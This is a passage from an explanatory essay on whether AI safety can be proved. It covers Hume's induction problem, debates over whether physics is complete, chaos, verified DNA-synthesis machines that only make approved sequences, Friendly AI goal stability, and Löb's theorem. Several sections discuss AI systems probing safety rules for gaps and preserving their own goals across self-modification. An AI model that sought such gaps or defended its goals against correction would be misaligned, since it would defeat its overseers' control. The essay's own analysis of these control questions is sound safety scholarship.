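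On these assumptions, the probability that transistors always work remains zero after any number of successes. "Always" requires r to be exactly 1, and a uniform prior spreads probability over infinitely many values of r, so each single value has probability zero.

Someone who takes physical laws seriously will therefore want a different prior. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.01 to an exceptionless law (r = 1) and spreads the other 0.99 evenly over all the rates. The law predicts a million successes with certainty, while the alternative predicts them with a probability of only 1/1,000,001. After the million successes, Bayes' rule gives the law a probability of

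0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,000,001) ≈ 0.9999.

The same million successes now support a different conclusion. The probability that the next million will all succeed is about 0.99995, where before it was one half. The data have multiplied the odds on the law by 1,000,001, whatever those odds were to begin with, and so the answer depends heavily on the starting point:

| Probability of an exceptionless law before the tests | Probability after a million successes |
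|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| one in a million | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.999999 |

More successful tests raise every probability except the zero, but never to 1. Only someone certain of the law before the tests can be certain of it afterwards.

A prior can be even-handed in more than one way, so the uniform prior is not a neutral choice that everyone has to accept. It treats all success *rates* as equally likely, but one could instead treat all possible *sequences* of successes and failures as equally likely. Half of the sequences that begin with a million successes continue with a success and half with a failure. The probability of success on the next use is then one half, as it was before the first test, and no amount of evidence will change it. The "no-free-lunch" theorems of learning theory generalise this result. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science Norton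 writes that he searched for a truly neutral starting point for a long time, but came to believe that none is possible because no calculus of induction can start out fully neutral and still learn from evidence.

The dated law is another difficulty. If we give the ordinary law 0.0099 of the 0.01 and the dated law the other 0.0001, the ordinary law starts out 99 times as probable. Both laws predict the million successes with certainty, so the tests leave that ratio unchanged. After the tests, the ordinary law has a probability of about 0.99, and further successes before the end of 2030 cannot raise it above 0.99.

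Bayes and Laplace's calculation avoided this problem only because it assumed a fixed success rate, which excluded the dated law before any data arrived. More generally, such calculations usually assume that the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this assumption as a natural way of making Hume's uniformity principle precise, so the calculations still rely on that principle as a premise. The philosopher Colin Howson accepts this. He holds that inductive reasoning is sound given appropriate premises, at least one of which must be empirical. On his view, a Bayesian calculation resembles a conditional guarantee that if the prior is reasonable, a particular degree of belief follows from the data.

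### Replies to Hume

Karl Popper agreed with Hume that induction has no justification, but denied that science uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that scientists propose bold conjectures and then try to refute them. If a law predicts that current will flow, and a correct measurement shows none, scientists can deduce that the law is false without using induction.

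This describes much of testing well. A single skid on the wet floor refutes the assumption that the brakes always slow the vehicle by at least 4 m/s². But an engineer also has to decide which of the unrefuted laws to rely on. The ordinary transistor law and the dated one have both survived every test, yet they lead to opposite predictions for January 2031. Popper said that some conjectures are better "corroborated" than others. If corroboration only describes past test results, it is no reason to rely on a conjecture in future, and if it is a reason, it seems to be a form of induction. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon for the objection that science could make no predictions at all if it kept strictly to Popper's rules. A safety guarantee is a prediction, so those rules alone cannot support one.

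Hans Reichenbach also thought Hume's argument was unanswerable, but he tried to show that using induction is still sensible. He compared our position to that of a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. Suppose the proportion of successes approaches a limit as observations accumulate. If we always estimate this limit by the proportion observed so far, our estimates will eventually come as close to it as we like. If there is no limit, no method can find one, so we lose nothing by using induction.

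Reichenbach's mathematics is correct, but other methods also reach the limit eventually. Someone could estimate the success rate of transistors as zero for the first billion trials, whatever happens, and use the observed proportion from then on. After a million straight successes, he would still estimate that transistors never work. Reichenbach's argument concerns the long run and allows almost any estimate in the short run, which is when people use machines. The philosopher Marc Lange also objects to the claim that we lose nothing by trying. The claim is true of a fisherman who risks nothing by casting his net in unknown waters, but not obviously true of someone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous machine or leave it off.

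Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that inductive inferences are justified by facts about their particular subject, not by universal rules. This would explain why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion while thousands are sometimes not, which puzzled John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century. A physicist can learn a lot about silicon from one pure sample because she knows that such crystals have the same structure. A warehouse manager who finds the floor dry on a thousand mornings learns much less about the next morning if he doesn't know the state of the roof. Norton says that Hume's problem cannot arise because there is no universal rule of induction to justify.

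Critics reply that these facts also need support from further inductions, which rest on further facts, and that this leads to either an endless regress or a circle. Norton answers that the facts of a mature science support one another in a dense network. Scientists may adopt a hypothesis provisionally to start an investigation and look for independent support later. He thinks circles of support are harmless unless they lead to a contradiction or leave the conclusions undetermined, and that scientists routinely correct both faults.

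Norton's reply probably doesn't answer someone who wonders whether the whole network will hold tomorrow, since all the observations in it come from the past. It is still the most useful of the replies in practice, because an engineer with an uncertain assumption can find out which facts make it reasonable and check them. It doesn't restore certainty, and Norton doesn't claim that it does. He holds that the possibility of failure is part of what makes an inference inductive.

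Gerhard Schurz has developed Reichenbach's idea with results from the mathematics of machine learning. He applies induction to *methods* of prediction rather than directly to events. His "meta-inductivist" predicts a weighted average of the predictions of all available forecasters, including any soothsayers. A forecaster's weight depends on how far its success rate has exceeded the meta-inductivist's own. Schurz shows that, whatever happens in the world, the meta-inductivist's success rate approaches that of the best available forecaster, and that there is a limit to how far it can fall behind in the meantime. The proof doesn't assume that nature is uniform. He then observes that forecasters who use ordinary induction have so far done much better than the rest, which gives us reason to favour ordinary induction.

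Philosophers have mostly attacked this last step. The theorem supports following the meta-inductivist, who could abandon ordinary induction tomorrow if it started to fail. Leah Henderson objected that the argument works only if the meta-inductivist's predictions stay close to those of ordinary induction, which requires an untenable condition. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, agreed that her version of the condition is too strong to be plausible, but replied that a much weaker one is enough. Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, raises two further problems for the same step.

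Even if Schurz is right, his theorem gives only limited assurance to someone who needs a machine to work. It shows that the meta-inductivist does about as well as the best available forecaster, who may still predict badly. Suppose that one forecaster uses the ordinary transistor law and another uses the dated law. Their records are identical until the end of 2030, so the meta-inductivist has no basis in those records for favouring either. If transistors then stopped working, the meta-inductivist would come to trust the right forecaster only after seeing some failures. A few mistakes make little difference to a forecaster's record over a long career, but the first failure of a safety system may kill someone.

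### Unknown physics and the best decision

Participants in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety has long been a topic, applied the problem of induction to an AI system that builds its own successor and uses a proof checker to make sure the successor will behave well. One of them wrote that the proof would be enough if physics were perfectly known, because mathematics remains true even after a trillion steps. But physics is not perfectly known, and some undiscovered part of it might invalidate the guarantee.

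Another participant answered that uncertainty is rarely a good argument against the possibility of making the best decision, because people can still make the best decision given their uncertainty, and they can treat that uncertainty precisely.

Both are right, because they are about different things. The possibility of unknown physics rules out an unconditional proof that the successor will behave well, but it doesn't stop anyone from choosing sensibly between designs. An engineer who can't prove that a vehicle's brakes will work tomorrow can still see that a second, independent set would make it safer. Even the best available decision may end in disaster, though, so showing that a decision was the best one possible doesn't guarantee its outcome.

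The second participant also disputed the claim that perfect physics would settle the matter. An AI system might preserve a goal that was provably stable but worthless to people, which is a case of the requirement gap. He added that an AI system interprets its observations according to the theory it starts with. If that theory differs from ours, the system will draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and no observation could persuade it to change its idea of reality.

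The table of priors supports much of this. Two systems that initially gave the same law probabilities of one in a million and 0.01 would, after observing the same million successes, give it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9999. They could then also differ on which decision is best. However, the claim that no observation could change a system's beliefs is too strong, because further successes would move both probabilities towards 1. Evidence is powerless only when a system has given the truth a probability of zero, or when the rival theories predict the same observations, as the two transistor laws do until the end of 2030.

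### Bridges

The problem of induction applies to every claim about what will happen in the world. Nobody can prove that a bridge will be standing tomorrow, because steel could lose its strength overnight without any logical contradiction. People are still right to drive across bridges. Anyone who rejects a safety guarantee for an AI system only because it rests on unproved laws of nature should, by the same reasoning, refuse to cross a bridge. Nobody can prove that an AI system will cause harm tomorrow either, so the problem of induction is no reason for pessimism.

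The lower bound on safety from the previous section can be used to compare the bridge with the AI system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laws of physics on which both depend have a probability of 0.9999 of holding over the next year. Given those laws, the remaining assumptions have a probability of 0.999 for the bridge and 0.9 for the AI system, and each is sure to be safe if all its assumptions hold. The lower bound is then about 0.9989 for the bridge and 0.8999 for the AI system. If the laws were certain to hold, the bounds would be 0.999 and 0.9. Hume's doubt lowers both bounds slightly and in the same proportion, and nearly all the difference between them comes from the other assumptions.

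Those other assumptions may be weaker for AI. Engineers know how thousands of earlier bridges have fared in similar wind and traffic, and they understand why the strength of one steel beam is a guide to the strength of another. With a new kind of AI system, they may have only a short record and little idea which of its features will carry over to new situations. A capable system may also create situations unlike any in that record. These differences in evidence don't depend on the problem of induction, and research can reduce them. If the laws governing everyday matter are already completely known, as some physicists claim, very little of the doubt about an AI system's effects comes from uncertainty about those laws.

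## What stays unknown when the laws are known

*The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) argues that physicists already know all the laws that govern everyday matter. Supporters of provably safe AI have used this argument to answer critics who say that science understands the world too poorly for proofs. Even if Carroll is right and the laws continue to hold, which Hume showed nobody can prove, proving what an AI system will bring about still requires finding out what state the world is in, carrying out the calculation, and describing living things, people and other software.

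### The case that everyday physics is complete

Carroll says the "Core Theory" is accurate and complete for the conditions people normally experience. The theory combines the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every known force except gravity, with Einstein's theory of gravity, applied where gravity is weak. His claim excludes black holes, the early universe, and things like dark matter that have no noticeable effect on us.

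The energy of individual particles, measured in electronvolts (eV), defines the range. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and nuclear reactions in the Sun involve 10⁸ eV or less. Carroll puts the upper limit of everyday life at 10⁹ eV, including a safety margin. Particle accelerators have thoroughly explored collisions up to about 10¹¹ eV, a hundred times higher. An object's total energy doesn't matter. Each proton in a speeding bullet, for example, carries only about 0.01 eV of energy from its motion.

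Passing many tests within a range doesn't usually show that a theory is right throughout it. Newton's law of gravity worked well for the planets, but nobody could tell in advance whether it would fail for strong gravity, high speeds or something else. Carroll argues that the Core Theory is different because it is an effective field theory, a kind of theory that specifies its own range of validity. Unknown phenomena at very high energies should make only tiny corrections to what happens at low energies.

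The theory could still be missing particles or forces. But it implies that any particle that interacts with ordinary matter can also be created by colliding ordinary particles. Measurements at an accelerator in Geneva ruled out another light particle that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos hardly interact. About 10²¹ pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one hits an atom. Other experiments show that any new force acting over more than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, which is already negligible between objects of human size.

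Carroll calls these good reasons but says an airtight proof is essentially impossible. He lists some ways he could be wrong, such as a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produces it and a cantaloupe doesn't. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, though he sees little reason to. He also says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that we understand the higher levels of reality, and that knowing about particles doesn't help much with psychology or economics.

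Supporters of provably safe AI want to make dangerous actions physically impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably safe systems* that drones, computer chips and laboratory machines should refuse to act without a proof that the action meets a specification. They argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In a talk later that year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that he meant harm being "impossible according to the laws of physics". Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI*, want each branch of engineering written in a formal language and grounded in fundamental physics. The plan needs physics that is good enough to reason from.

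### The freezing point of water

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published an essay criticising the work of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, so proofs about AI systems in the physical world would be proofs about rough approximations. Omohundro replied in the comments that we do completely understand the fundamental laws, and cited Carroll.

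Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that hosted the essay, offered to bet against this at high odds. He expected physicists to find at least one common experience that depends on physics they don't yet understand. He argued that nobody can calculate what the Core Theory predicts about turbulence or most manufacturing processes, so nobody would notice if it were wrong about them. Newton's errors about the solar system also looked like noise until people had a better theory to compare them with.

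Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, sided with Omohundro. He said that physicists know how to get from the Core Theory to chemistry, and from chemistry to the mechanics of solids and fluids, through a series of approximations. They know what each approximation leaves out and why it is safe to do so. For example, no simulation of freezing water includes the gravity between its molecules, because it is known to be far too weak to matter.

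The two then argued about freezing water. Byrnes was confident that a hypothetical computer with unlimited power, running the Core Theory with no approximations or adjustable numbers, would give the correct freezing point. Habryka said that a highly educated person who knew the theory but had never seen ice or done an experiment would have no idea how water freezes under pressure, where it can form exotic ices such as Ice VII.

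They could both be right. The law would be false if the magical computer gave the wrong freezing point, but it may be true and still be no use to someone who needs the answer for a proof if nobody can do the calculation. Byrnes himself noted that supercomputers seem able to simulate only about two protons or neutrons from their quarks, whereas an oxygen nucleus has 16.

Byrnes seems to have the better argument about whether the law is true. Two very different ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism agree to about one part in a hundred million, and it is hard to invent a process that would change how water freezes without also changing the results of measurements like these. But Habryka is right about whether anyone can derive the law's consequences, and Byrnes said he probably agreed with him about formal verification.

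In practice, people measure the freezing point of water and use the result. The warehouse engineer does the same with her brakes. She could try to derive the braking rate from the electrons in the rubber and the concrete, but it is far easier to drive the vehicle across the floor and measure how quickly it stops, and the result will almost certainly be more accurate. That result is still a premise from observation, and she would need it even if she knew every law of particle physics.

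### A verified program and an unverified landing

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance spacecraft. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified its software with a tool called PropCheck, but the guarantee did not cover its landing on Mars. The physics of a falling object with a parachute and rockets is well understood, so unknown physics was not the obstacle to proving more.

About half of all Mars missions have failed, according to Dickson, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%. The historical average includes many early attempts, so it probably overstates the risk for a modern spacecraft. But whatever the total risk is, better software cannot remove the 80% that comes from other sources.

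Verified software is getting easier to produce. In a later talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems asked to write formally verified code succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, but only 27% of the time in Lean. Future landers may therefore carry much more verified code. To prove that one of them will land safely, engineers would still have to know the strength of its parachute, the wind during its descent, and the ground at its landing site, none of which follows from a law of physics.

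### Chaos and the starting state

We can use a law of motion to predict what happens next if we know the current state. Carroll says the Core Theory accurately predicts how a quantum state will evolve "given" that state. We have to supply that state, and in some systems a tiny error in it soon ruins the prediction.

Suppose that the warehouse vehicle knocks a hard rubber ball off a shelf, and the ball bounces around the floor between the round legs of the racks. If it hits a leg slightly to one side of where we expected, it leaves at a different angle and misses its next predicted position by more. Systems in which small errors grow like this are called *chaotic*. Say that the ball bounces once a second and that each bounce doubles the error. If we know its starting position to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the error after n seconds is

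0.001 mm × 2ⁿ.

After 10 seconds the prediction is still excellent, with an error of about 1 mm. After 20 seconds the error is about a metre, and we may no longer know which side of a rack the ball is on.

If errors double every T seconds, an initial error e grows to a size L after T × log₂(L/e) seconds. When T is one second, measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only about 10 seconds, because a thousand is about 2¹⁰. To predict the ball's position to within a metre after 100 seconds, we would have to know where it started to within about 8 × 10⁻³¹ m, whereas an atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ m across. Quantum mechanics rules out knowing both the position and the speed of a ball anywhere near that accurately, so better instruments would not help.

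These numbers are invented, and many systems are much less sensitive to measurement error. In the vehicle theorem, for example, an error of 5 cm in the distance reading changes the stopping point by 5 cm.

Chaos also doesn't rule out every proof about the distant future. When a commenter on Dickson's essay raised the problem, Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way of proving things. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy E stays the same, so on a spring of stiffness k it can never be further than √(2E/k) from the centre. For 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, that limit is 0.2 m, however long the weight keeps moving.

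Something similar works for the ball. If the floor is level and nothing pushes the ball, it can never move faster than it did at the start. If every window can withstand a ball at that speed, we can prove that the ball will never break one, even if we don't know where it will be. But we can't prove that it won't roll under the foot of a worker who walks past a minute later.

A designer can therefore look for properties that don't depend on the details, as Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued in answer to Dickson. The participant who had raised the problem doubted that simplifications like the spring's exist for complex thinking systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that an intelligent system's behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thought that people could constrain the system and prove that it stays within those constraints.

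For living things, even collecting the starting data is a huge task. Dickson cites a project in which scientists at Google spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes, and the data would describe one person's brain at one time.

### The cost of computing the answer

Even with perfect starting data, someone has to calculate what happens next. Dickson gives an example from 2022, when researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell. They chose an especially simple cell, with about 2 billion atoms, to make the problem manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 20-minute periods. Simulating every cell in a body for a year would therefore take about 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as that one and had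 no effect on each other.

Faster computers and better algorithms will shorten the calculation, but nobody would attempt it this way. Scientists use approximations, and a proof then has to show how wrong the approximation could be. Tegmark and Omohundro write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and they list finding and bounding the errors as an unsolved challenge. An AI system that is very good at mathematics might find bounds that people have failed to find, but it would still need measurements of the body or machine in question.

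Dickson goes too far when he says that only a complete simulation of a virus and a human body could show precisely what the virus would do. Knowing that a virus is almost certainly harmless would be useful even without a precise prediction. People take medicines whose effects nobody has simulated atom by atom. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug regulation, under which a company has to "prove" to experts that its drug meets safety standards. But the company does this with clinical trials, which provide inductive evidence about patients and can miss a rare side effect. A proof of the same kind for an AI system would be an estimate.

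Sometimes an engineer can avoid depending on a calculation that might take too long. Omohundro gives the example of a program that searches for a solution to a hard logical puzzle. It may be impossible to prove how long the search will take, so he suggests giving the program a time limit and a safe alternative. The warehouse vehicle could search for a route around an obstacle and brake if it hasn't found one within a tenth of a second. The engineer can then prove that the vehicle will either have a route or start braking by then, but not that it will ever deliver its load.

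### People

The consequences of many AI systems depend on what people do with their outputs. Dickson considers a chatbot that is supposed never to contribute to misinformation. A user might post its answer on social media, put it in a political speech, or email it to a stranger. The developers don't know which, so they can't say whose mind they would have to model. The example also has a requirement gap, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and it isn't clear whether that should count as misinformation.

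Carroll's argument does not help predict the consequences of AI behaviour, as he would readily agree. A user's brain presumably obeys the Core Theory, but nobody can use the theory to work out what she will do with a paragraph of text.

People also affect whether a well-designed machine stays safe. Omohundro discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. He asked why the designers had not protected the bridge from collisions, and why the ship's backup generator did not power its propulsion. Better engineering, supported by proofs, might have prevented the disaster.

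Another participant replied that a safe design is only the first of several steps. Managers must approve it without cutting essential features, shipbuilders must follow it, and crews must operate and maintain the ship properly for decades. All this must go right for some 60,000 ships. Provable design helps with the first step, but he thought that failures were more common in the others. Omohundro agreed that this was true today. He expected robots to take over much of the physical work, with formal rules governing everything from raw materials to maintenance. That would replace some assumptions about people with assumptions about robots and sensors, which would still need checking, though they might well be easier to check.

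Existing engineering rules also depend on people meaning well. Bridges that follow the rules rarely fall down, but one critic commenting on Dickson's essay said he could deliberately design a bridge that followed them all and still collapsed. The rules come from experience with engineers who wanted their bridges to stand, so they may have gaps that only someone looking for them would find. Proving that a design follows the rules would then not guarantee that the bridge stands. The same problem matters for AI because Tegmark and Omohundro want protection against systems that actively search for such gaps.

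### Other people's software

The consequences can be impossible to prove even when physics is not involved. A participant in the same discussion gave the example of a program that exchanges ordinary messages with a database on the internet. The database has a bug that nobody has found, and a particular sequence of normal messages triggers it.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle reports its position to such a database. Its makers could prove that it sends only correctly formatted messages and, as in the participant's example, that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But they can't prove from the vehicle's program alone that its messages will never crash the database, because that also depends on the database's program. They could prove that the vehicle has no effect on anything outside itself only by stopping it from sending messages.

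Software is in many ways the easiest case. A computer program can be simulated down to the last bit, with no rounding error in the starting data and no need for quantum mechanics. If an AI's makers had the code of both the AI and a program it interacts with, they could in principle verify the two together. But the internet has far too many other programs for that, and their owners may keep the code secret or change it later.

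Omohundro proposes replacing the world's insecure software with verified software, and expects AI to make this quick and cheap. A verified database wouldn't have the bug if its specification ruled it out. He accepts that the transition will be difficult and dangerous. Until it is complete, verified programs will have to work alongside unverified ones.

### Safe DNA and approved DNA

The most heated disagreement was about machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus. They write that with provably safe infrastructure, an AI system for biochemical design would not make designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and a DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety.

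Dickson took this to mean that the machine would come with a proof that the DNA it made was harmless, and he argued that such a proof is far out of reach. A sequence might encode a new virus, or it might do harm if inserted into a human cell. Predicting either would require modelling bodies in enormous detail. Dickson also quoted Dalrymple and colleagues, who hope to show that the risk of a sequence having harmful applications is below a cautious limit.

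Omohundro said that critics had misunderstood him. He agreed that nobody can yet tell automatically which sequences are harmful, but he wanted something much simpler, a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. He complained that anyone can now buy, for a few thousand dollars, a synthesis machine with no controls on what it makes.

Dickson has good reason to read the 2023 paper as he does, since "provably safe for humans" is a claim about what happens to people. But the paper also contains Omohundro's version. Much of the paper describes secure hardware that checks whether a request obeys a set of rules, for instance by verifying a digital signature, before it lets a device act.

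To see why Omohundro's version is provable, suppose that the machine's program compares each requested sequence, letter by letter, with the entries on the list, and sends the start command only if one of them matches exactly. The theorem is:

for every sequence s, if the program sends the start command for s, then s is on the list.

DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², possible sequences of 1,000 letters. The proof covers all of them without checking each one, because it depends only on how the comparison works, not on facts about viruses or bodies. It would cover a deadly virus that nobody has thought of yet, which doesn't match because it isn't on the list.

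The other theorem would have to be:

for every sequence s, if the program sends the start command for s, then s will not harm anyone.

A verifier can't start on the second theorem until somebody defines harm and supplies a model that connects sequences of letters to illnesses. Whether a sequence harms anyone also depends on what people do with it after it leaves the machine. The second theorem would follow from the first if everything on the list were harmless, but the board would need evidence from biology to justify that premise.

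Even the first theorem is about a program, not the physical machine that runs it. Omohundro wants sensors that detect tampering and delete the secret keys the machine needs to operate. If the machine relies on digital signatures instead of a stored list, its security also depends on nobody being able to forge one, which cryptographers usually have to assume because they can't prove it. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that her machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or backdoors. He thinks this would take intensive and continuous inspections.

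Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked as a smaller test of whether proofs can cover physical devices. A commenter on their essay called this a beautiful test of the whole approach and offered to bet up to $10,000 against its success. He expected that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when somebody picked the lock.

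An approved list also blocks every harmless sequence that isn't on it, and research often needs sequences that nobody has made before. In another comment under the same essay, someone who had declined an invitation to be a co-author with Dalrymple and colleagues challenged readers to write a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would prevent unsafe outcomes without also preventing the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research. Omohundro's answer is to be extremely conservative when safety is unclear, and to let a committee approve new work, as committees at high-security laboratories already do. The machine could then provably block anything the committee had not approved, but the committee might still approve something dangerous.

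## What can be proved about the AI's own computation

Omohundro's approved list of DNA sequences allows a proof because the theorem is about a comparison inside a program, not about what a virus does to a body. Some researchers have proposed treating a whole AI system this way, by proving something about how it chooses its actions and leaving the consequences of those actions unproved.

### Searching for winning moves

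*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played world champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell just by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but they might be able to tell that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones.

A simple chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each position it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the move leading to the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the move leading to the lowest. A programmer can prove that the program does this correctly in every legal position. The proof requires no information about the opponent, so it can't show that the program will win. The scores are only estimates of who is winning, and moves beyond those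 the program considered may decide the game. A proof that Deep Blue searched correctly could have been valid both in 1996, when it lost a match to Kasparov, and in 1997, when it won the rematch.

Yudkowsky and colleagues hope for similar guarantees about what an AI system is trying to do, given what it knows. Suppose the warehouse vehicle estimates the chance of a collision on each route. Its makers could prove that it always takes the route with the lowest estimate. But if the estimates are calculated for a dry floor and the floor is wet, the vehicle may still hit a rack on that route.

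Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search themselves, so they knew which lines of code to prove things about. A trained neural network is harder to prove things about because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, none of which is labelled as the network's aim. To prove what the network is trying to do, someone would first have to define "trying" in terms of those numbers.

### What the advocates of Friendly AI claimed

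The idea of proving things about an AI system's motives comes from work on "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AI whose benevolent motivations remain stable as it improves itself. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) noted that engineers prove chip designs correct because a chip with 155 million transistors cannot be patched after release. He suggested that an AI system might check changes to its own code in a similar way, and so keep its goals through many changes.

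Many people understood this as a promise to prove that an AI system would be safe. Kornai (2012) wrote in *Bounding the impact of AGI* that Yudkowsky's approach "sought mathematical guarantees of friendliness" and had met with considerable scepticism. One sceptic, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in a 2006 blog post that such a proof was impossible.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) that nobody could build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense. He added that if Yudkowsky had ever used the phrase, he had probably meant proofs about the system's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. A reader then sent him passages from 2008 in which Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he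 meant, so the misunderstanding was not entirely the readers' fault. Omohundro also used strong language in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), a Self-Aware Systems page that recommended proof as the best current technique for "guaranteeing system safety".

Muehlhauser gave his disclaimer because the specification may not capture everything people care about and the proof may contain a mistake. He took his examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently factor very large numbers. Cryptographers believe that factoring is too hard for this to be a danger, but they haven't proved it. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting messages the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it didn't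 cover that attack. In 2007 cryptographers published a new kind of digital signature with a proof of its security. Two years later, other researchers showed that it was easy to break. The four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A program that checks every step of a proof makes this kind of mistake much less likely, though the program may have bugs too.

The post also claims that a Friendly AI "definitely won't work" unless someone proves it correct. This claim is much harder to defend than the disclaimer, because a proof is one of several sources of confidence. Muehlhauser himself calls proof a useful complement to testing.

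Steve Rayhawk, another of Yudkowsky's co-authors, suggested a more modest target in an online comment. He wrote that a sufficiently unfavourable environment could subvert any physical system, so "you wouldn't want to prove perfection". He would rather prove that the system could recover from any disturbance about as well as if its designers had planned for that specific disturbance. He admitted that nobody knew how to state this mathematically. Such a proof would also have to cover more than the system's computation, because recovery depends on what the disturbance does to the system.

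### Keeping a goal through many changes

In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred the term "provably steadfast" AI. He wanted a system that would keep its initial goals even after it had improved itself so much that its creators no longer understood it. "Steadfast" describes what such a proof would show better than "friendly" does, because a system can be steadfast in pursuing a bad goal.

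Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that most goals should be stable in an AI system that can predict the effects of changing itself. Their example is Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and so would probably refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. Similarly, a system that judges each proposed change by its present goals will normally reject a change that would replace them.

But the system could make a mistake. An agent whose plan fails can usually learn from the failure and try again, but if a faulty change damages the agent's goals, it may no longer want to repair them. Yudkowsky and colleagues think an AI system may have to make a million changes to its code in a row without a catastrophe. As with the controller that makes a million decisions, a 99% chance of success would require a risk of about one in a hundred million at each step. No practical amount of testing could show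 that a change was that safe.

Proof is attractive here because the risk of error need not grow with each step. MIRI quotes a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky explains that if a system of axioms is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms or the proof checker are faulty. If they are sound, every approved change preserves the goal, so the total risk of approving a change that doesn't is at most 1%, whether the system makes ten changes or a million.

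This plan faces a logical obstacle. Suppose an AI system acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Suppose also that it can build a successor that follows the same rule but can find more proofs. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, so it has to argue generally that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

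The difficulty is proving in T that whatever T proves is true. Let S be the statement that a particular action is safe. The AI system needs to prove, in T, "if T proves S, then S". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system like T can prove this only if it can already prove S.

Löb's theorem follows from a famous result of Kurt Gödel, that no consistent formal system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The argument goes as follows:

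1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. Add "not S" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove S.
3. If "not S" contradicted T, then T would prove S. So in proving that T does not prove S, the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent. This means that "not S" does contradict T, and so T proves S.

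If the AI system could prove in its formal theory T that any action T proves safe is safe, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. A sound theory can't do this. The AI system can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only one with still weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, calling it the Löbian obstacle. Researchers have since found partial ways around it for idealised agents.

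Although the obstacle prevents a system from proving that its own reasoning is always right, the system can prove particular facts about a successor, such as that the successor's code still contains the old braking rule. Human engineers likewise verify chips without first proving that their own reasoning is sound.

### Proofs about neural networks

Suppose that the makers of the warehouse vehicle replace its braking rule with a tiny neural network. The network takes the distance reading x, in metres, and computes:

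a = max(0, x − 0.25)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

score = 0.5 + a − 3b

The vehicle brakes whenever the score is above zero. Units a and b are ReLUs (rectified linear units), a type common in real networks that outputs zero unless its input is positive. The makers want to prove that the vehicle brakes at every reading from 0 to 0.75 m.

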